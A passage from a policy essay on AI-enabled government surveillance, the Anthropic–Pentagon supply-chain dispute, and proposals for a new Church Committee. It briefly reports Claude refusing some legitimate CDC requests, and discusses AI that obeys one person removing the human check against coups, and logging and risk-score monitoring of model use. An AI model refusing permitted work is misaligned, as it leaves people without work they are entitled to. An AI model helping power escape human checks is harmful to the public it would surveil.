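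The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and said that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on March 3. The law Hegseth cited lets the secretary exclude a supplier when an adversary might sabotage or subvert a national security system. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in a memorandum that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during military operations and had become "hostile" in the press. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael told Amodei in an email about draft contract language that "we are very close here."

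Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws. In California, Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled for the company on most of its claims on August 27. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing them, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin also held that the Pentagon could choose another vendor. The government's appeal was still open in October (Wilczynski and Farrell 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*).

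The Pentagon won the other case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the designation, citing an active military conflict. On September 25 the court upheld the designation 2–1. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (November 20, 2026), Morse thought the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive panels in three major cases since 2018.

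The lawsuits concern how the government may treat a supplier. They do not settle how much AI-enabled surveillance of Americans the law allows.

### Who should set the limit

The Pentagon's first argument is that Anthropic's restriction was unnecessary. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans and that doing so was illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

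Its deeper objection is to a private company deciding which lawful operations the military may carry out. The military answers to a president whom voters can remove and to a Congress that can change the law or withhold money, while Anthropic's leaders are unelected. Terms such as "mass surveillance" are vague, and a supplier that interprets them for itself could withdraw a tool that troops depend on. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by keeping control over lawful military uses.

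Patel supports Anthropic but finds this part of the Pentagon's case persuasive. He asks readers to imagine Elon Musk reserving the right to cut off the military's satellite internet if he decided that Congress had not authorized a war. Patel writes that in Hegseth's place he would probably have turned down the contract too, but he objects to the government trying to destroy a company that would not sell on its terms.

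Parnell's assurance is weaker than the argument about elected government because it depends heavily on what he meant by mass surveillance. Agencies cannot legally wiretap Americans at will, but they buy location data and search Section 702 messages without a warrant. An official could have AI combine such records on millions of people and claim that every step was lawful. Patel adds that the NSA justified its bulk collection of phone records by calling them all "relevant" to investigations. He goes too far in saying that Americans have no Fourth Amendment protection for data they share with companies, since the *Carpenter* ruling protects some phone location records.

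The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two civil liberties groups that have long worked on these gaps, backed Anthropic in the Washington case with their *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae* (2026). Guariglia, whose organization also backed Anthropic in court, thinks Congress should set the rules when the military tries to override a company's limits. The Pentagon similarly holds that limits should come from the law. The two sides disagree about whether current law is good enough and what a company may refuse until Congress improves it.

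A company's refusal may not hold for long. ITT's refusal to join SHAMROCK ended once Western Union had agreed. Hegseth likewise reminded Anthropic that it had competitors, and OpenAI soon signed its own agreement with the Pentagon. In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (Windows on Theory, 2026), the OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak welcomed that deal's conditions but said that the real test would be the safeguards and monitoring, not the contract's wording. Patel expects that by 2028 the government could use freely available models without any company's consent. He still values Anthropic's refusal because it helps establish a norm. The refusal also made the disagreement public, which the telegraph companies never did with theirs.

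### Documented uses and feared ones

The Anthropic dispute was about what the Pentagon might do. Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular military operation. The known uses of AI on personal data mostly involve other parts of government.

In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department was using AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students so that it could revoke the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. That June, 404 Media reported that immigration agents had a phone app, Mobile Fortify, that identified people from a picture of their face. Guariglia pointed to police "real-time crime centers," where software combines information from many sources, sometimes hundreds. He also cited China, where the government uses AI to analyze social media, camera footage and other data to find dissidents.

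The Office of the Director of National Intelligence has created a marketplace through which intelligence agencies can buy personal data. That makes large-scale analysis easier, but agencies can buy data without having AI analyze it. Similarly, Guariglia said that federal use of such software on messages collected under Section 702 "would" make the problem much worse, but did not claim that this use was happening.

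None of these American cases involves an agency using AI to read citizens' private messages in bulk or to keep a running profile of the whole population. The student visa reviews come closest to what the Church Committee found, because officials were searching for political views, though the targets were foreigners and the posts were often public. The lack of a documented case is only modest reassurance about secret programs, since SHAMROCK had been running for nearly thirty years when the committee exposed it.

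### Fewer people to refuse or to leak

AI could also change who knows about a program. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025) that leaders who want to seize or keep power illegally have always needed other people's cooperation. If enough soldiers and officials refuse, the attempt fails. AI that could do their jobs would remove that check, especially if its developers built it to obey one person or if a small group had sole access to the best systems. Patel makes a similar point, citing the East German border guards who would not shoot at the crowds in 1989 and describing a future government staffed by "extremely obedient employees."

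Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar were writing about coups, but the Church Committee's history gives good reason to extend their argument to intelligence oversight. Pyle's disclosures about the Army, Hersh's story about the CIA and, decades later, Snowden's documents all depended on people whose jobs let them see something they thought was wrong. If software did most of the reading and sorting, fewer people would be in that position.

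The chance that an employee would talk was a weaker check than it may seem, since SHAMROCK stayed secret for so long. An AI program would still need people to order it, run it and use its results, and one of them might talk. But leaks were rare even when thousands of employees had access, so involving far fewer people could make a program more likely to stay secret for a long time.

One advantage of software over a human staff is that it can record everything it does. The NSA kept its MINARET reports out of the normal files, but today reviewers can check many of the FBI's Section 702 searches, and a judge learned of the search aimed at campaign donors through such a review. An AI system could log every question an official asked it and every document it consulted, and an inspector could use another AI system to review the logs.

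Developers can also train models to refuse illegal requests, and Davidson and his coauthors recommend doing so for any request that would assist a coup. But refusals can block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to find a fix. Officials may also see a model that refuses orders as dangerous, much as Michael feared that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. Patel favors models with a moral sense of their own but admits that "one person's virtue is another person's misalignment." An agency running a freely available model could also try to train it not to refuse.

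Logs have a similar weakness, because they help only if someone outside the agency can read them. The version of Claude made for national security customers gives each request a risk score and records the score. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitoring system cannot stop the model from answering. An outside investigator would have to get those records from the government.

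## Calls for a new Church Committee and whether the model would work

Congress has a stronger legal claim to an agency's AI records than any other outside investigator. People were calling on it to create another Church Committee long before AI was one of the reasons.

### The calls after Snowden

The libertarian Cato Institute was already recommending a successor to the Church Committee before Edward Snowden's disclosures. In 2014 Frederick Schwarz, the committee's former chief counsel, argued for one in The Nation's *Why We Need a New Church Committee*. He had long wanted an inquiry into the years after September 11, but an earlier one would have covered only George W. Bush's presidency and probably split along party lines. After the disclosures, an inquiry would have to cover Barack Obama's presidency too. Schwarz thought the original committee held together partly because it found that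 six presidents, from both parties, had abused their secret powers.

Schwarz wanted a new committee to copy two of the Church Committee's agreements with the agencies. Under the first, the agencies could black out informers' names in the documents they handed over, but the committee could press for a name if it needed one. Under the second, the agencies could read draft reports and object to details, but the committee made the final decision. For example, it named the telegraph companies that had supplied telegrams to the NSA, although the White House objected. A parallel House inquiry refused such agreements and leaked heavily, which Schwarz gave as one reason it failed.

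EFF's *A Church Committee for the 21st Century*, written after the 2015 reforms, proposed a joint House and Senate committee with equal numbers from each party. An even split would make the committee's findings more credible but would also let either party block a subpoena. Democrats had a one-seat majority on the Church Committee. After the 2018 midterms, 27 groups asked the House for a broad review of intelligence practices, according to Demand Progress' *In Wake of Midterms, 27 Groups Endorse Crucial Reforms to Strengthen Oversight* (2018).

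The calls of 2014 and 2015 were about bulk collection and weak oversight, not AI. A footnote in the EFF paper quotes Jim Jordan, an Ohio Republican who was running his own investigation in 2023, as saying in 2013 that the amount of data the NSA collected had surprised everyone in the country.

### The Weaponization subcommittee

In January 2023 several Republicans refused to support Kevin McCarthy for speaker of the House until he agreed, among other things, to a "Church-style" investigation of the FBI and other agencies. The House then voted 221 to 211, with no Democratic votes in favor, to create the Select Subcommittee on the Weaponization of the Federal Government. In a clip played by The Intercept (2023), Jordan, its chairman, justified it by saying that dozens of whistleblowers had come forward about politics in the Justice Department. Like Church, the subcommittee's founders saw an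 FBI that acted against people for their opinions, and they wanted the same remedy.

Over two years the subcommittee subpoenaed technology companies and questioned officials, and in December 2024 it published a final report of some 17,000 pages. It mainly accused the Biden administration of pressing social media companies to remove lawful posts. At least two of its reports discussed AI. One accused the National Science Foundation of paying for automated tools to censor speech, and another, from December 2024, accused the federal government of trying to control AI to suppress speech. The subcommittee's work on banks was the closest to the Church Committee's. It reported that Bank of America had given the FBI, without any legal order, a list of customers who used its cards in Washington around the time of the January 6 attack.

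In New Lines Magazine, Loch Johnson, a former senior aide to Church, wrote about plans for a Church-style investigation of the FBI. The headline called the investigation "the show trial of the century." Johnson had questioned FBI officials under oath for Church and knew how such a committee could do good. An article listed on Just Security's *Church Committee* page called Jordan's panel "nothing like" the original, which it described as honest oversight that led to improvements. Gary Hart, a member of the original committee, also rejected the comparison.

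The critics had good grounds. Jordan's panel concentrated on a sitting president of the other party, and its mandate covered open criminal investigations, including some of Donald Trump. Democratic staff disputed that the panel's first FBI witnesses were whistleblowers and reported that one had taken money from Kash Patel, who later became FBI director.

The subcommittee's defenders answer that it found real abuses. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote to Jordan in August 2024 that the Biden administration had "repeatedly pressured" the company over posts about COVID-19. The IRS stopped most unannounced home visits after the subcommittee took up a complaint about one. Critics also called Church partisan, and he ran for president in 1976.

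A one-party panel can uncover useful information but has more trouble turning it into law. The subcommittee's work produced no major statute, and Trump took up its theme in an executive order, which a later president can revoke. Democrats investigating Trump's agencies in 2027 would start with much the same disadvantage.

### The calls of 2026

AI entered the case for a new committee on January 22, 2026, when Kia Hamadanchy of the ACLU testified to a House task force about newly released files on Martin Luther King Jr. Hamadanchy (2026), in *Statement of Kia Hamadanchy*, warned that AI could make existing surveillance programs both larger and more invasive. Most of the examples came from the Department of Homeland Security:

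- Immigration officials have said that a match from the face recognition app Mobile Fortify is "definitive," and that an agent may disregard a birth certificate that contradicts it.
- The Border Patrol uses license plate readers as far away as Illinois and Michigan to look for suspicious journeys. The public doesn't know what algorithms it uses or what counts as suspicious.
- Palantir, a data analysis company, has been developing a tool called ELITE that reportedly puts possible deportation targets on a map, opens a file on each and scores how likely an address is to be current.

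The Department of Homeland Security did not exist in 1975, and a new committee that looked only at the CIA, the FBI and the NSA would miss it. But Hamadanchy asked for a much broader inquiry, into "the exercise and abuse of executive power." Howard Baker complained that assassination plots distracted the Church Committee, and a committee on executive power in general would have far more to distract it.

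Since winning both houses of Congress in November, Democrats have announced many investigations, but AI-enabled surveillance has not been prominent among them. Jim Himes, who will chair the House intelligence committee, plans to investigate retaliatory firings, pressure on analysts, covert operations and the administration's ties to intelligence contractors, according to The Straits Times' *House Democrats to investigate Trump’s handling of US spy agencies* (2026). *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, a tracker by Hendrix and Jackson (2026), has a category for surveillance by Homeland Security, but its latest entries in late November were about the chip company Nvidia. One proposal on Just Security uses the Church Committee as a model, but for an inquiry into the Trump family's business dealings.

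### The conditions of 1975 and 2027

In December, Crespo, Hathaway and Malhotra (2026) urged the incoming Congress, in *Lessons from a Century of Congressional Investigations*, to learn from earlier inquiries how to achieve lasting reform. The Church Committee had advantages that a new one would lack. Between 1947 and 1974, about 400 bills to improve oversight of intelligence failed, according to The Nation's *How the Powerful Derail Accountability*. But after Seymour Hersh's story about the CIA, the Senate created the committee almost unanimously, with only two hours of debate.

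A vote like that is unlikely for an inquiry into Trump's agencies. Still, surveillance divides both parties, and the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees favor renewing Section 702. That is a good reason to use a select committee with members from outside the intelligence committees. The committee could also give Republicans more reason to take part by starting with the Biden years, when agencies first used Claude and a FISA court opinion revealed that the FBI had misused its searches for Americans.

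AI-enabled surveillance has not yet produced a scandal like the one Hersh started. The immigration tools come closest, but many Republicans support the deportations they are used for. The war with Iran weighed more heavily in the midterms: *After Good Faith* (Curlee, 2026) cites polling in which almost three-quarters of voters called it a major influence on their choice.

Congress now has a stronger legal claim to secret information than it did in 1975. The agencies must by law keep the intelligence committees informed, and the committees have staff with security clearances. But officials can ignore this requirement. Richardson (2026), in *February 5, 2026*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, held back a whistleblower complaint that the law required her to pass on. Members learned of it about six months after the whistleblower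 filed it.

The biggest change is in how the White House treats congressional investigators. Gerald Ford's officials stalled, but they negotiated with the Church Committee. On November 9, 2026, before the new Congress had met, White House counsel Will Scharf warned the incoming chairman of the House oversight committee that planned investigations "may cross the line into blatant criminality." Two days later, a US attorney in Texas began sending the chairman and four Democratic senators demands to preserve records. The law professor Steve Vladeck thinks the threats are empty. He explains in *Congressional Oversight Isn't a Crime* (2026) that disputes over the limits of congressional investigations have always been civil, and that the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members who conduct such investigations. The clause does not protect an NSA analyst or a company engineer who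 testifies.

Julia Curlee, who spent a career at the CIA, wants Congress to demand answers about what she calls an assault on the intelligence community. Her title suggests that Congress can no longer take the administration's good faith for granted. That matters a great deal for the Church model because the deals Schwarz recommended depend on good faith. A committee loses little if an agency blacks out only informers' names, but it may never know if the agency also blacks out embarrassing material. A new committee would need staff who could inspect the originals, and it should try to get important records from two separate sources. The NSA's late discovery of a SHAMROCK file suggests that even the original committee would have benefited from such checks.

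Witnesses would be harder to find too. Curlee wrote in *What They Want to Hear* (July 2026) that firings and the loss of security clearances were teaching intelligence staff to keep quiet. She told a Lawfare podcast that people at CIA headquarters treated some things as common knowledge but would not say them in public. However, the administration has pushed out hundreds of officers, and a committee could hire some of them. It would also need engineers to read system logs and test models. The Church Committee managed with many staff who were new to intelligence, and a modern staff could use AI to search the documents. But Congress has been slow to build such expertise. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Amy Zegart blames electoral incentives and turf battles between committees.

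Enforcing a subpoena in court is slower than it looks. In 1974 the Supreme Court made Richard Nixon surrender his White House tapes, and in 1975 it held that judges could not block a valid congressional subpoena. In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), a case about the president's personal records, it told judges to weigh Congress's purpose, the evidence for it, the breadth of the subpoena and the burden on the president. The Niskanen Center quotes a warning that litigation can undermine an investigation even when the law favors Congress. The House subpoenaed Donald McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019, but he did not testify until June 2021, after that Congress had ended.

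A 2020 paper on Just Security called subpoenas, budget cuts and impeachment "ill-suited" to an executive unwilling to cooperate. But the new Congress will have leverage in 2027 because the administration wants Section 702 revived, and the current certifications expire in March. Congress could insist on seeing records before it revives the program. It would lose much of that leverage if the outgoing Congress renewed Section 702 in this month's defense bill.

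### What investigators would need

An inquiry into AI-enabled surveillance would need at least six kinds of records.

| Record | What it would show | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Which agency bought which tool, and for what purpose | Classified programs; subcontractors |
| Usage logs | Who used the tool, when and how often | Automatic deletion |
| Prompts and outputs | What officials asked for and what they received | Classification; open investigations |
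| Data sources | Which databases the tool searched or combined | Incomplete inventories |
| Test results | How often the tool was wrong, and about whom | Trade secrets |
| Legal opinions | Why lawyers thought the use was lawful | Executive privilege |

The prompts officials give AI systems could be the most revealing evidence. COINTELPRO memoranda are damning because FBI officials wrote down what they were trying to do. An official who asks an AI system to list a protest's organizers and their weaknesses has also left a written record of intent. Investigators would also need to know which version of a model produced an answer, because a later version might respond differently.

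Deleted logs are the most urgent problem because a subpoena cannot recover them, so a surveillance inquiry should first ask how long agencies keep their records. The CIA destroyed videotapes of its interrogations in 2005, and software can delete logs on a schedule without anyone deciding to hide them. In October, the senior Democrats on two House committees asked for a closed briefing on AI in military operations, including vendor contracts and how long officials keep AI-related documents (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*).

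Some records may never have existed. Hamadanchy cites a report by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that found intelligence agencies did not know how much commercially available information they were collecting or what they were doing with it. Trade secrets are a smaller problem, because companies generally have no right to withhold them from a congressional subpoena and a committee can study them in private.

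With SHAMROCK, both the NSA and the telegraph companies knew about the handovers of telegrams, so investigators could check one account against the other. An AI company may know much less about how an agency uses its model. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it could give a committee contracts and test results but not the prompts. The committee would have to get the prompts from the agency it was investigating.

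Private firms also have a new reason to stay silent. On November 20 Trump ordered federal contractors and subcontractors to tell the White House about any congressional request concerning their work with the executive branch. According to Higham's *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress* (2026), these firms must withhold communications that officials consider privileged or risk losing current and future contracts. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Protects the Executive’s Privileges* (2026) presents the order as a defense against congressional overreach.

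Ford's administration tried something similar. In 1976 a House subcommittee chaired by Bella Abzug sought the telegraph companies' records. The administration argued that executive privilege covered them, but company executives testified anyway. That year the administration also sued to stop AT&T from giving another House subcommittee the FBI's requests for national security wiretaps, which AT&T had been willing to do. An appeals court refused to rule outright for either branch and pushed them toward a compromise, which they reached in 1978. Trump's order goes further because it threatens a company's business, and a firm that depends on government contracts may prefer a fight with Congress to losing its main customer.

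### Whether to legislate first

Some advocates want rules now. In June, EFF told Congress that governments must not adopt powerful AI without strong safeguards (Richman, 2026, *EFF Testifies to Congress on Protecting Americans’ Rights from Government AI*). A new inquiry could give Congress an excuse to put off decisions it can make today. Congress already knows that agencies buy location data and that FBI agents have misused Section 702 searches. After the Church Committee finished, it took more than two years for FISA to become law.

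The opposing argument is that Congress has legislated before without knowing the facts. Spaulding (2008) noted that the law creating Section 702 also ordered inspectors general to spend the next year finding out what President Bush's warrantless surveillance program had done. Senator Arlen Specter, a Pennsylvania Republican, complained that Congress was "buying a pig in a poke."

Two reform bills deal mainly with problems Congress already understands. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying Americans' phone locations and many other personal records from data brokers when they would otherwise need a court order to get them. The House passed it 219 to 199 in April 2024, with 123 Republicans and 96 Democrats in favor, although the Biden administration opposed it. The Senate never voted on it, and it expired when that Congress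 ended.

The Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026 carries forward a broader bill that Ron Wyden and Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, introduced in 2023. The 2023 bill would have required a warrant for most US-person queries, restricted data purchases, and extended protections to Americans' messages collected under Executive Order 12333. Congress has not enacted the 2026 bill, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January. A Democratic majority could force votes on such reforms, but *Reclaiming the Majority Is One Way to End Warrantless Surveillance* (Baratta, 2026) still called the effort an uphill battle.

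Both the 2023 bill and the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act control how agencies get access to data. They would leave less data for AI to analyze, but they set no general limit on what software may do with records an agency lawfully holds. The Border Patrol could still run any algorithm on pictures from its own license plate readers.

A warrant rule for searches might also miss some uses of AI. FISA defines a query as the use of "one or more terms" to retrieve communications. An analyst who asked an AI system to read everything in a database and report who seemed to be planning a protest would not have entered any American's name. Congress could write a rule for that case, but it would first have to find out whether the agencies' tools can do this and whether anyone has used them that way.
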